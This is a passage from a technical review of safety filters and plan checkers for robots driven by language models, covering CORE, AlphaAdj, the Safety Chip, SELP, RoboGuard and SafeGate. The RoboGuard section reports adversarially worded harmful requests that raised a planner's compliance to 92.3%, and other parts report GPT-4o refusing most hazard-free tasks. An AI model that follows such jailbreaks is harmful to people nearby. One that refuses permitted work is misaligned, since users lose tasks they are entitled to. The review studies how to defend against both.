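The arm works in static scenes, which software maps before the arm moves. Ravichandran and colleagues developed CORE for a mobile robot that enters a building without a map or a list of rules, with only a general instruction from its operator to behave safely in context.

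The robot sends camera images to a vision-language model, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. The model returns a short justification and two lists of predicates, one for safe regions and one for unsafe ones. Each predicate applies one of four operators to a kind of object:

- ON(floor) selects the pixels of a surface meant for travel.
- NEAR(table) selects the pixels of the table itself, despite the operator's name, and marks them as a collision risk.
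- AROUND(wet_floor_sign) widens the sign's outline to include its surroundings. The model should also use it for people, who need some space.
- BETWEEN(cone) fills in the area that stretches across a group of cones, so that a row of them becomes a closed barrier.

A segmentation network finds the pixels that belong to each kind of object. CORE joins all the safe regions and removes all the unsafe ones to get the safe part of the image. Everything else counts as unsafe, including anything missing from the model's output.

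The fixed operators are somewhat crude. AROUND widens an outline with a 50-pixel kernel, or about 25 pixels on each side, whatever the distance. With the simulated camera, that comes to roughly 27 cm for a sign 3 m away and 64 cm for one 7 m away, although the wet patch is the same size either way.

A controller can't steer by pixels, so CORE uses the depth camera to place them in three dimensions and then projects them onto a floor grid with 20 cm cells. Each cell keeps a count of its safe readings and its unsafe readings, and its score is

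n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe).

Cells whose score reaches a threshold τ form the safe set. At a threshold of 0.7, a cell with 8 safe and 2 unsafe readings passes with a score of 0.8, while a cell with 6 safe and 4 unsafe readings fails with a score of 0.6. Ravichandran and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 in their experiments, so both cells would have passed.

The barrier function h is the signed distance to the edge of this set. The filter is otherwise standard, with α(h) = 0.25h, so the robot may approach the edge at no more than a quarter of its remaining distance per second. At the top speed of 0.35 m/s used in the researchers' calculations, the filter starts to slow the robot 1.4 m from the edge. At 0.4 m, it allows a maximum approach speed of 0.1 m/s.

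### What the grid score leaves out

Ravichandran and colleagues write the score as the probability that a state is safe, but it is only a frequency. If 0.8 were a calibrated probability, 80% of cells with that score would be safe. Nobody has checked this, and there is good reason to doubt it, because all the pixels in one frame depend on a single answer from the vision-language model.

Suppose the model misses a wet floor sign in one frame, which adds eight safe readings to a cell. It recognises the sign in the next frame, but a chair now hides most of the cell, so this frame adds only two unsafe readings. The cell's score is 0.8, although the model classified it as safe in one frame and unsafe in the other. More frames don't necessarily help, because images taken a few centimetres apart are almost identical, and whatever caused a mistake in one will probably cause it again in the next.

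To quantify missed hazards, the researchers define m(r) as the probability that a new observation correctly detects an unsafe region at distance r. They allow for correlated mistakes in two ways. First, they set aside a share γ of environments in which the model may keep missing the hazard no matter how many observations it makes, and they count all of these as failures. Second, in the remaining environments, they set m below the measured detection rate, so that each observation counts for less.

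Now let r be the distance to the nearest hazard that the robot has not detected. The proof follows the quantity c/(r + ℓ), where c and ℓ are positive constants. It grows as the robot approaches the hidden hazard and equals c/ℓ on arrival. If the robot makes enough observations, or drives slowly enough, to maintain

E[c/(r + ℓ)] ≤ c(δ − γ)/ℓ,

then the theorem limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe region to δ. This is a limit for the whole journey, not for each moment.

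The main step uses Ville's inequality. If the expected value of a nonnegative quantity never rises, the probability that the quantity ever reaches N times its starting value is at most 1/N. Reaching the hazard corresponds to 1/(δ − γ) times the permitted average, so its probability is at most δ − γ. Adding the share γ of hopeless environments bounds the total probability by δ.

With this method, Ravichandran and colleagues derive a certificate that the robot will complete at least 90% of journeys safely. They assume 4 m of travel at 0.35 m/s and about 3 seconds for each answer from the model, which allows three observations. Gemma correctly recognised unsafe regions 85% of the time on 100 test images, but they use 75% in the calculation. If misses are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.25³, or 1.6%. In their own timings, an answer took 4.4 seconds, which leaves time for only two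 observations and raises the chance of missing both to 6.3%, still below the 10% the certificate allows.

But this margin depends on assuming that the model's errors are independent across observations. The main text assigns a third of the permitted risk to environments that defeat the model, whereas the calculation in the appendix sets this risk, γ, to zero. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge there that this assumption is not conservative. If the model always failed in a quarter of environments and never in the others, further observations would not help, and the guarantee would fall to 75%. The test images also came from the same experimental setup as the robot runs, so neither percentage is a measured rate for a different kind of building. The calculation covers only the model's answers and excludes errors in segmentation and depth.

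### Two premises behind the filter

CORE also needs the ordinary barrier argument to hold while the map is changing, so Ravichandran and colleagues assume that new information never marks the robot's current position as unsafe. Otherwise, a map update could put the robot outside the safe set without the robot having moved.

CORE's implementation discards depth readings closer than 3 m, because nearby objects block the camera's view, and beyond 7 m, because the estimates get worse. New readings therefore can't change the cell under the robot, which almost guarantees the premise. However, the map can still miss hazards. A hazard straight ahead stays in the usable band for 4 m of travel, about 11 seconds at top speed. If the model has not recognised it by then, the robot drives on, and its map still shows safe floor. The map also omits anyone who steps out 2 m ahead, because they are inside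 the 3 m cutoff.

A system that used the nearby readings would regularly break the premise, because a person can walk up to a robot and the robot will then be inside the space that AROUND(person) reserves. If the robot is then 40 cm inside the forbidden region, the barrier condition requires it to move toward the edge at 0.1 m/s or faster, so it can't stand still. A robot with only a forward-facing camera might have to back up without seeing where it is going.

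This matters for the second premise, that the filter can always choose a zero command. CORE assumes the robot reaches any commanded velocity immediately, so a zero command keeps its position and h constant. Inside the safe set, a constant h always satisfies the barrier condition, so the quadratic program has a solution even if the robot is boxed in.

The paper attributes this to control-affine dynamics, but the robot must also stay still when the command is zero. For a robot with momentum, the command is an acceleration or a motor force, and zero acceleration means the robot keeps rolling. The argument approximately holds for a slow robot. At 0.35 m/s and a braking deceleration of 1 m/s², the robot stops in about 6 cm, less than a third of one grid cell. A much faster robot needs a safe set that takes speed into account, as in the braking example. Ravichandran and colleagues name high-speed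 driving as a case that needs a better model.

### CORE in simulation and on a walking robot

The simulated tests used a warehouse, a hospital and an outdoor residential area. In six tasks, the researchers placed the goal so that an unfiltered robot would do something wrong, such as drive through a line of cones, approach an operating forklift or cut across the grass. In six others, the direct route was acceptable and the filter was not supposed to intervene. The researchers ran each task five times from random starting positions.

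CORE prevented the unsafe behaviour in 28 of 30 unsafe runs and completed 29 of 30 safe ones. An "oracle" version, which received the correct rules in advance, prevented it in 29 and completed all 30 safe runs. When a language model wrote the rules before the run without seeing the building, the system prevented the unsafe behaviour in only 5 of 30 runs. It relied on general rules, such as avoiding hazard indicators, which worked for little besides prominent signs. A filter that only avoided obstacles completed every safe run and prevented the unsafe behaviour in none of the unsafe ones, as the choice of tasks would suggest.

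The difference between 5 and 28 successes is good evidence that looking at the scene helps. It is weaker evidence for the 90% certificate, although Ravichandran and colleagues present it as validation. Even if all 30 runs were independent, 28 successes would be consistent with a true rate as low as 78% at 95% confidence. The runs were five repetitions of six tasks, so they carry less information than 30 independent runs would.

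One of the two unsafe failures happened in the hospital. The camera image showed the wet floor sign clearly, but Gemma listed only a trash can and a table and concluded that there were no hazards. *HomeGuard* attributes failures of this kind to unfocused perception rather than poor reasoning. That fits this case, since Gemma recognised the sign and its meaning in the other four runs of the same task.

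Results on the 100 test images varied widely with the model and prompt. Gemma's 27-billion-parameter version was right in 88% of cases and took 4.1 seconds per answer, while the 12-billion version was right in 75% and took 2.2 seconds. Qwen3-VL, a model of similar size that reasons at length before answering, also reached 75% but took 26.6 seconds. When the researchers removed the written justification from Gemma's output, its accuracy fell from 91% to 61% on safe regions and from 85% to 77% on unsafe regions. Removing the instructions for the four operators lowered these accuracies by only 1 and 5 points, respectively.

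CORE also ran on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. It succeeded in 13 of 15 safe runs and 13 of 15 unsafe ones. One of the four failures came from an overcautious rule. In the other three, the software missed an object or put a constraint in the wrong place. These were errors in segmentation and depth, which the certificate does not cover. The barrier filter caused no failures in simulation or on Spot.

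### Letting the model adjust only the caution

*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) gives the model much less authority. In its system, AlphaAdj, measured obstacles determine the safe set. A vision-language model rates from the camera image, on a scale of 0 to 1, how strongly the robot should yield to what is ahead. The rating changes only the gain α in the barrier condition, so it affects how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle but not where the boundary lies.

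A formula based on distance and speed sets the highest permitted gain, and the model can only lower it. For a robot moving at 0.25 m/s with 1.5 m of clearance, this cap is 0.4. The model rated a cardboard box 0.357 and a person 0.513, which would reduce the gain to about 0.29 for the box and 0.18 for the person. If the latest rating is more than 1.8 seconds old, the controller ignores it and uses the cap. The controller runs 60 times a second and never waits for the model, which takes 0.158 seconds on average to produce a rating. Chen and Chandra get this speed by using a small model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, and reading the rating from the probabilities it assigns to the next digit.

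The simulation placed either a person or a harmless object in exactly the same spot. AlphaAdj passed the person with 1.55 m of clearance and the object with 1.14 m. Three other methods used only geometry, so they treated the two alike. A fixed cautious gain can produce a similar margin around people, but it lengthened the route past the object by 5.0%, compared with 1.4% for AlphaAdj.

The extra room helped when the person moved unexpectedly. In one cluttered warehouse scene, AlphaAdj avoided the person in every trial, while all three geometric methods collided in every trial. Chen and Chandra searched a range of movements for conditions in which the methods differed, and they do not report the number of trials, so the result shows a possible benefit rather than a typical one. The only evidence from a physical robot is one controlled encounter with a person.

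The small model's ratings also distinguish people from objects rather poorly. It rated a hospital bed at 0.553, higher than the person, and the researchers defend this because beds can move. On five matched pairs of images, the average gap between person and object ratings was 0.14 for Qwen and 0.80 for GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 is too slow for their system.

AlphaAdj cannot handle the wet floor, because there is no obstacle for α to act on. *Embedding Semantic Risk into Distance Fields and CBFs* (2026) lets semantic information change both the shape of the distance field and the barrier constraint.

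### Respecting a set and choosing the right one

The proofs for all these filters cover only what happens after the model has answered. If the assumptions about motion and sensing hold, the robot stays in the set h(x) ≥ 0 that the software built from the answer, but no theorem shows that a sensible person would have chosen that set. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026), which applies barriers to image and motion generators, reports that in preliminary experiments the formal guarantee held but the intended safety property failed, because the barrier represented that property poorly. *ShieldVLA* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem, in that its safe set, learned from a vision-language model's scores, reflects the scoring rubric rather than the simulated robot's true motion.

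CORE's theorem comes closest to closing the gap because it includes the probability that the model misses a hazard. But that probability is an input, so someone has to measure it by comparing the model's answers with human judgement in places like the one where the robot will work.

Writing the formula for a safe set is easier than deciding what the formula should require. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) had a language model write four different barrier functions for one fixed requirement, keeping a car in its lane, and the resulting trajectories all overlapped. Many formulas will work once the requirement is settled, but a mistake in the requirement, such as leaving out a wet floor, carries over into every formula that expresses it.

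The right set is hard to define partly because it depends on things these systems leave out. Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, point out that Brunke and colleagues' language model uses only object labels, while CORE does not take the task into account, so the same room produces the same hazards whatever the robot is doing. Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, add that the room's layout matters. For example, a shelf between the cup and the laptop would catch most of a spill. They scale down the risk by comparing the straight-line distance to the laptop with the shortest route through open air. If the cup is 30 cm above the laptop but the route around the shelf is 60 cm, the severity weight halves. Their planner minimises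 the resulting risk but does not prove that the cup stays out of any region.

Sosa Guzmán and colleagues also measured how well recent models identify hazards from an image and a task. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o missed 25% of hazards, Claude Fable 5.1 missed 6.3%, GPT-6 missed 2.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 0.7%. The researchers then made the models choose from a fixed set of functions, such as "avoid above", whose output a filter can use directly. GPT-4o's miss rate fell to 7.5%, but Gemini's rose to 23.6%, and four of the seven models missed more than before. So newer models recognise many more hazards than the models used in most of these filters, but they can lose some of that ability when their answers have to fit a short list of spatial relations.

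Models can also refuse tasks that are safe. When GPT-4o received the task and a written description of the scene, it refused 58 of 90 tasks that involved no hazard. When it received the image instead of the description, it still refused 49. With both the image and the fixed functions, it refused none of them, and it still rejected all 96 requests that no change of route could make safe, such as heating a metal cup in a microwave.

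Correctly identifying a hazard doesn't guarantee a safe run. In three simulated scenes with avoidable hazards, the complete system finished the task without entering a hazardous region in 80%, 60% and 58% of runs. With collision avoidance alone, the figures were 0%, 10% and 0%.

Supporters of a fixed safe set can object that the safety argument depends on a language model again, which they wanted to avoid. *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (2026) supports their view and judges safety only by measured clearance, regardless of the semantic model's confidence. Dwedar and colleagues acknowledge that wider margins absorb small measurement errors but cannot make up for a vision-language model that systematically misreads the scene.

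The harm a misreading can do depends on what the model is allowed to change. Brunke and colleagues' filter builds its collision constraints from measured points, then adds the model's rules. If GPT-4o omits the laptop from those rules, the arm may carry water over it but still won't hit it. AlphaAdj likewise falls back on its geometric cap. CORE has no such fallback, because its model determines which surfaces are safe.

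## Checking the plan before the robot moves

The filters described so far act on motion. They keep the robot's body, or the cup in its gripper, out of some region. But an instruction can be harmful even if the robot never touches anything. A robot told to block a fire exit can drive there slowly, keep well clear of people on the way, and still create a hazard by stopping in front of the exit. Driving past the exit would be harmless, so a safety check has to consider what the robot will do there and for how long, and that information is in the plan.

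Plans are also worth checking because rejecting one is less disruptive than interrupting a motion. After a rejection, the robot stands still for some seconds while the model writes another plan, whereas a filter that interrupts a motion may stop the arm while it is holding a pan of hot oil. Stopping can even break a safety rule, for example if the robot halts after opening the fridge and leaves it open.

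### From a rule to an automaton

To check a plan automatically, software needs the rules in temporal logic, usually the variety called linear temporal logic (LTL). Its building blocks are propositions, statements such as "the robot is in the bathroom" that are true or false at each moment. Engineers write "always" as G, "eventually" as F and "until" as U. The fridge rule becomes

G(open → F closed),

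which means that whenever the fridge is open, it must be closed at some later point. "Don't enter the bathroom before the living room" becomes

¬bathroom U living room.

This is slightly stricter than the English sentence because the standard "until" also requires the robot to enter the living room eventually. A robot that stays in the kitchen all day therefore breaks the rule. Expressing only the prohibition requires a weaker operator.

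Software then compiles each formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that moves from one to another as the propositions change. The fridge rule needs two states, one for "nothing left to close" and one for "fridge still open". The first is an accepting state, meaning a plan may end there. Opening the fridge moves the automaton to the second state, which the checker allows because closing the fridge moves it back. The bathroom rule also has a dead state, which the automaton reaches if the robot enters the bathroom first, because no later action can correct the violation.

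The checker therefore rejects any action that leads to a state from which no accepting state can be reached, and it does not let the plan end unless the automaton is in an accepting state.

### The Safety Chip

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) puts such a checker behind a language-model planner. A person writes the safety rules in English, GPT-4 translates them into LTL, and an LTL expert checks the formulas. The planner doesn't know the rules. It proposes actions one at a time, and the automaton accepts or blocks each one.

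When the automaton blocks an action, the system has GPT-4 explain the violation and adds the explanation to the planner's prompt, which the researchers call reprompting. Without an explanation, the model would probably choose much the same action again. In one example, the robot is in the kitchen and has to reach the toilet. Two rules require it to enter the living room before the bathroom and the bedroom before the living room. The planner first proposes the bathroom, then the living room, and the automaton blocks each one. On the third attempt, the planner proposes the bedroom, and the rest of the plan passes.

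The researchers tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. When they only put the rules in the planner's prompt, the robot obeyed them in 54% to 62% of runs. With the automaton and expert-checked formulas, it obeyed them in every run. That result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers defined a violation as entering an invalid state of the automaton, and the simulator supplied the truth of every proposition. The 98% task completion rate is more informative, because it shows that enforcing the rules rarely kept the robot from finishing a task. Without the expert's check, safety fell to 84% in one set of tests and 94% in the other, and task completion fell to 76% and 88%, because mistranslated rules let violations through and blocked legitimate plans.

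The team also ran tests with a Spot robot in a room with 23 mapped objects and landmarks, using up to ten rules for each of two tasks. With the rules in its prompt, the planner finished 98% of its runs but obeyed the rules in only 34%, and in none of the runs with more than five rules. With the Safety Chip, it also finished 98% of its runs, and it obeyed the rules in all of them. The researchers assumed that the formulas were correct and that no mechanical failures would occur, because they wanted to test planning.

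Newer models follow written rules far better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the safety rules as formulas and checked their plans for 91 long household tasks. In the updated results, 89.9% of GPT-5.5's plans and 91.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's were safe. This weakens the case for an external checker, but one is still useful because about one plan in ten was unsafe.

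Reprompting also assumes that the model will find a safe alternative once it is told the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a test in which software agents that carry out transactions often failed to do so. A checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study outside robotics. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, made sure every simulated task had a safe solution.

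### Voting on the translation

*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote in place of the expert. A language model explains and paraphrases the user's command in 20 ways, and a second model, trained for the purpose, writes ten formulas for each paraphrase. Software sorts the 200 formulas into groups of logically equivalent ones and picks a formula from the largest group. Voting raised the share of correct translations from 88.4% to 98.0% on drone navigation commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% on commands for an arm that sorts blocks.

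The researchers reason that if a model is right more than half the time, a majority vote gives high confidence. This holds if the errors are independent, but the results show that they aren't. If each of 200 independent formulas had an 88% chance of being correct, the majority would almost never be wrong, but it was wrong for one drone command in 50. In those cases the model presumably misread the command in much the same way each time, so more votes would not correct the mistake.

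SELP also enforces the formula earlier than the Safety Chip does. A language model writes a plan word by word and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Suppose the rule is to visit landmark B before landmark A, and after "Goto" the planner gives A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. The automaton finds that going to A leads to a dead state. SELP sets A's probability to zero and rescales the others, so B has 0.76 and D 0.16, and the model chooses again. This technique, constrained decoding, needs access to the model's probabilities, but it avoids the repeated queries of reprompting. SELP took 6.4 seconds on average to plan a drone task, while the Safety Chip took 28.1.

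SELP's plans satisfied 95.2% of 500 test commands for the drone and 93.6% of 500 for the arm. The Safety Chip reached 84.4% and 73.2%, and GPT-4 without a checker reached 37.6% and 30.8%. Constrained decoding accounts for much of the gain, since SELP without it reached only 80.8% and 69.6%. Training the planner on tens of thousands of example plans contributed about as much. The researchers call these figures safety rates, but the rules are about the order of steps, such as visiting the orange room before the black one. The tests measure whether a planner can follow complicated instructions, and a plan that correctly carried out a harmful instruction would pass.

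### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Dantas and colleagues regard translation as the bottleneck of the approach. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. They also rate the evidence behind seven of the field's nine main claims as very uncertain, because each rests on one or two studies.

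Translation into temporal logic goes better, though results vary widely. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems without examples to follow. Zhan and colleagues found that 71.4% of GPT-5.5's formulas for household rules were equivalent to the correct ones, compared with 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1, an older model. SELP's 98% is not directly comparable because its creators generated the formulas first and had language models turn them into English. Every test sentence therefore had a tidy logical structure behind it, whereas people who write safety rules don't start from a formula.

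GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made no syntax errors in these tests, so a grammar check would have caught none of their wrong formulas. Smaller models also write formulas that are valid but wrong. In *LTLGuard* (2026), the best of the compact models with a plain prompt wrote a syntactically valid formula in 95.7% of cases and a correct one in 68.5%.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes current models as accurate enough to be useful in practice, but they made some mistakes repeatedly. They often reversed if-then rules. "If the stove is on, an adult must be in the kitchen" would become "if an adult is in the kitchen, the stove must be on", which permits an unattended stove and forbids an adult from being in the kitchen when the stove is off. Given a requirement that the person who started a call may talk and the others may only listen,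 the models often formalised only one of these two parts. In the aerospace requirements, GPT-4o overlooked a timing condition and required an output immediately on entering a mode.

A rule that is too strict is noticed quickly, because the robot stops doing its job. A rule that is too weak can go unnoticed until someone gets hurt, because the checker keeps certifying every plan. In both cases the automaton works correctly and the fault is in the rule. Yang and colleagues rely on earlier research showing that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one. Having experts check the formulas may be adequate in a factory, but few households have anyone who can read LTL. The researchers suggest that future systems could confirm rules through dialogue.

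### Rules written for the place

Both systems need someone to state the rules for each task. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which instead derives rules for the robot's surroundings from a few general principles. Ravichandran also led the work on CORE, which applies a similar idea to motion.

A designer gives RoboGuard rules such as "do not harm anyone", "respect privacy" and "stay away from hazardous areas". In the first stage, a language model reads these rules, the list of robot commands and the current map, a graph of regions with the objects that can be reached from each. It reasons through the rules one at a time and writes formulas. If the map contains a construction area, it may write G ¬goto(construction area), so the robot must never go there. For an emergency exit it can write

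G(goto(exit) → F ¬goto(exit)),

which lets the robot go to the exit but not stay.

An adversarial instruction is a request worded to make a language model do something it would otherwise refuse. The model that writes RoboGuard's rules isn't given the user's request, so the wording can mislead the planner but can't directly affect the rules.

The second stage turns the proposed plan into a sequence of propositions and runs it through the automaton. If the plan ends in an accepting state, it goes ahead. Otherwise, the paper says, it is replaced by a plan that follows the user's wishes as far as the rules allow. The printed algorithm, however, returns only the safety formula in this case, which specifies what the robot must avoid but keeps none of the rejected plan's useful steps. The accompanying theorem guarantees that the result is always safe "as determined by the safety specifications",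 meaning the formulas from the first stage.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with a GPT-4o planner and 70 harmful requests, each in three kinds of simulated environment. Without RoboGuard, the planner complied with 1.3% of the requests when they were plainly worded and 92.3% when they were adversarially worded. RoboGuard reduced the second figure to 2.3%. In the hardest test, it let through 5.2% of the unsafe plans. In a test of 35 adversarial requests on a wheeled robot, RoboGuard reduced compliance from 100% to zero, though with only 35 trials the true rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence.

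The remaining failures occurred when the model left out a rule it needed. In some scenes, for example, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of environments, removing the written reasoning before the formulas raised the unsafe rate from 4.3% to 12.8%, much as removing the justification hurt CORE. RoboGuard allowed all ten safe tasks, but these were requests such as counting chairs or inspecting a plant, which don't come close to breaking any rule.

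The map is also a weak point, because RoboGuard can account for a person only once that person is on it. In one run on the real robot, the planner received an instruction to find and hit someone. RoboGuard allowed the search because no person was on the map yet. When the camera found a person, RoboGuard wrote a rule against approaching them.

### A gate in front of the planner

In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) argue that a formula catches only what somebody thought to check. The command "Bring the bottle to the person in the bedroom" violates no rule, but the bottle may contain bleach and the person may be a small child. Their system, SafeGate, therefore examines the command before any plan exists, and it can ask a question as well as accept or refuse.

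A language model first checks the command for hazards, then the surroundings, and finally the robot's information about the user. At each step it considers physical injury, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and harmful consequences, which gives 12 combinations. Harmful consequences include dangers that appear only afterwards, such as an object left where someone could trip over it.

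The categories come from ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, and ISO 12100, a general standard on machine safety. ISO 12100 distinguishes a hazard, such as a sharp knife, from a hazardous situation, in which a person is exposed to the hazard, and from the harm that may follow. The researchers adopt this approach but not the standards' full requirements, so passing the gate is not evidence that a robot complies with either standard.

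SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template from a library written by people. Ordinary code makes the decision:

- It rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented.
- It asks the user if important information is missing, or if it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented.
- If no template fits a hazard, it holds the command until someone adds one.
- Otherwise it authorises the command.

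An authorised command receives a Task Safety Contract, which combines the conditions from the matching templates. Invariants must hold in every state, guards must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions stop the robot. Before execution, SafeGate simulates the plan symbolically, tracking conditions such as open doors, hot objects and the distance to people. During execution, it checks guards and abort conditions before each action, and invariants and abort conditions after it. After a violation stops the robot, the planner can't restart it.

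The researchers tested the gate on 230 commands they wrote themselves. It authorised 92.8% of the safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones. GPT-4o with a single prompt also blocked all the unsafe commands but authorised only 51.8% of the safe ones. SELP authorised 26% of the unsafe commands and RoboGuard 39%.

RoboGuard's 39% is far higher than the 2.3% its own creators measured, and each team did best on the test it had designed. The gap is probably due to the different hazards in the two tests. Ravichandran and colleagues used requests that clearly violate one of three general rules, while Obi and colleagues included commands whose danger depends on missing information or later consequences.

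SafeGate's zero also excludes the ambiguous commands, for which the right response was to ask. SafeGate asked in only 28.3% of these cases, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o. The researchers say that it settled others by reasoning, but they don't report how many of those decisions were right. It also blocked all the tasks in 30 further simulated scenarios, but all 30 were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have scored the same. These numbers all concern the gate, and the paper describes the contracts and their monitoring on a real robot only qualitatively.

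### Rules kept as text

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, keep a library of safety rules, called a Constraint Space, in plain English instead of translating them. A small network represents each rule as a point in a 512-dimensional space. It uses the task and a description of the scene to calculate a boundary through that space, and selects the rules on one side as the ones that apply. GPT-5.5 then writes a plan with those rules in its prompt. Before the robot moves, a second model, the Safety Inspector, checks the plan and supplies a corrected set of rules if the plan fails. After three failures, the robot calls for human help.

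On 150 new combinations of task and scene, the network found only 37.5% of the applicable rules, compared with 24.3% when the same number of rules was chosen by similarity in meaning to the task and scene. The Inspector therefore has to catch most of the omissions. Its largest version made the right pass-or-fail decision in 97.7% of 390 cases and recovered 98.1% of the missing rules, but only 67.1% of its complete corrections were exactly right.

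The system learns from approved corrections. Over five successive groups of ten scenes, human reviewers judged 30%, 40%, 20%, 20% and 50% of the final plans to be both safe and complete. These results are too uneven, and the groups too small, to show steady improvement. The system's rules are in English, so a householder can easily read and correct them. But without a formula there is no automaton to check the plan, so its safety depends on a language model's judgement of risk.

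### The knife between A and B

All five systems check actions such as "go to the drawer", whereas people get hurt during the seconds that such an action takes. Take the rule "never hold a knife near a person":

G ¬(holding knife ∧ near person).

A robot has to carry a knife from a counter at A to a drawer at B, 4 m away. Halfway along, a person stands 0.3 m to one side of the straight line. "Near" means within 1 m. At A and at B, the robot is just over 2 m from the person, so the formula is true before and after the action, and the plan passes. But on the straight path, the robot is near the person for 1.9 m, which takes 3.8 seconds at 0.5 m/s, and the knife comes within 0.3 m of the person. A collision filter with a margin of 0.25 m might slow the robot down but would let it through.

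The checker accepts the plan because it receives only the two ends of the knife's path, "far, far", not because the logic is at fault. The usual mathematical treatment, which *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) sets out, divides the space into regions, labels each with the propositions that hold there, and applies the formula to the whole path. The knife's sequence would then be "far, near, far", which the automaton rejects.

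Zhan and colleagues tried to measure what plan checks miss by also checking simulated motion, and found hazards such as a lighted candle close to paper. Only 67.3% of GPT-5.5's simulated runs and 55.0% of Claude Opus 4.7's were safe, compared with about 90% of their plans. The plan and motion checks used different sets of tasks, so moving from symbolic plans to motion may not explain the whole difference.

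SafeGate would miss the knife, because it checks before the robot leaves A and after it reaches B. RoboGuard's rules name destinations, and its "goto" command uses a graph search that looks for the most efficient path, so a ban on going to the person's region doesn't stop the robot from crossing it on the way to the drawer. SELP's automaton likewise reads only the places named in the plan, and a separate controller flies the drone between them. The planner of Wu, Liu and colleagues can add a useful step, such as putting away a pair of scissors before the arm reaches past them, but its rules are only in the prompts, and they state that the system doesn't replace motion-level safety control.

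The Safety Chip comes closest because it tracks each proposition "at and between each action". If a sensor reported "near person" along the way, the automaton would register a violation, but the robot would already be at the 1 m boundary with the knife in its gripper. To reject the action in advance, the system would have to predict the route, and Yang and colleagues assume a perfect model of what each action does.

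To close the gap, the plan checker has to hand the motion layer four things:

- the meaning of "near" as a distance, here 1 m
- the person's measured position p, updated as the person moves
- the period during which the rule applies, from grasping the knife until letting go of it
- the point that must keep its distance, preferably the tip of the blade and not the centre of the robot.

With x as the position of that point, the rule becomes a barrier function,

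h = ‖x − p‖ − 1,

which the filter enforces for as long as the robot holds the knife. The third item matters as much as the distance. Without it, the robot would have to keep 1 m away from everyone at all times and could never hand anybody a cup. A path planner can use the same information to choose a better route. The shortest path that stays 1 m from a person who stands still is 4.25 m long, so obeying the rule costs 25 cm.

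Researchers have methods for handing over more complicated formulas. *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (2026) describes signal temporal logic, which extends temporal logic to continuous quantities such as distance and measures by how much a path satisfies or violates a rule. The straight path with the knife scores 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 m. *Patching Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions for Temporal Logic Specifications with Bounded Controls* (2026) distinguishes two ways of designing a controller for a formula. One divides the robot's states into a finite number of cells and adds margins for the resulting error, and the other uses barrier functions directly. *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses the logic together with a barrier. Its planner samples many paths, combines them and moves the result back into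 the safe region if it violates the barrier.

None of the five systems passes its rules on in this form, but some systems in other parts of the field do. Brunke and colleagues turn a language model's answers into barrier functions for the arm. Lin and colleagues' traffic check calculates the states a car can reach during an action, not only at its end, and SafeHarness checks the geometry of a robot's route. These methods suit prohibitions that can be written as a distance or a region. The duty to close the fridge can't be written this way, so an automaton above the controller still has to track it.

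## Making the planner weigh risk

Filters and plan checkers stop bad proposals after the planner makes them. Other researchers want the planner to make fewer bad proposals in the first place, reasoning that a planner that predicts hazards will seldom need a filter or checker to stop it.

In the braking example from the first section, no filter could stop the robot in time when a person stepped out from behind a door 0.7 m ahead. A planner that accounts for people coming through doors could have slowed the robot from 0.8 to 0.6 m/s on the approach. The robot would then have stopped 0.52 m from the person, just outside the forbidden zone.

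To make that choice, the planner has to accept a small but certain delay to avoid a larger harm that probably won't happen, so it needs a way to compare plans with uncertain outcomes.

### Three measures of risk

The simplest measure of risk is expected harm, the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a scratched table counts as 2 units of harm and a broken wrist as 50. Plan A has a 2% chance of breaking someone's wrist, and plan B has a 50% chance of scratching the table. Both have an expected harm of 1, so a planner that minimises expected harm ranks them equally.

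A chance constraint separates them. If the probability of any harm above 10 must stay below 1%, plan B passes and plan A fails.

Conditional value at risk is the average harm over the worst share of outcomes, for example the worst 5%. For plan A, that 5% consists of the 2% of cases with a broken wrist and another 3% in which nothing happens, so the average is (2 × 50 + 3 × 0)/5 = 20. For plan B, the table is scratched in all of the worst 5% of cases, so the average is 2.

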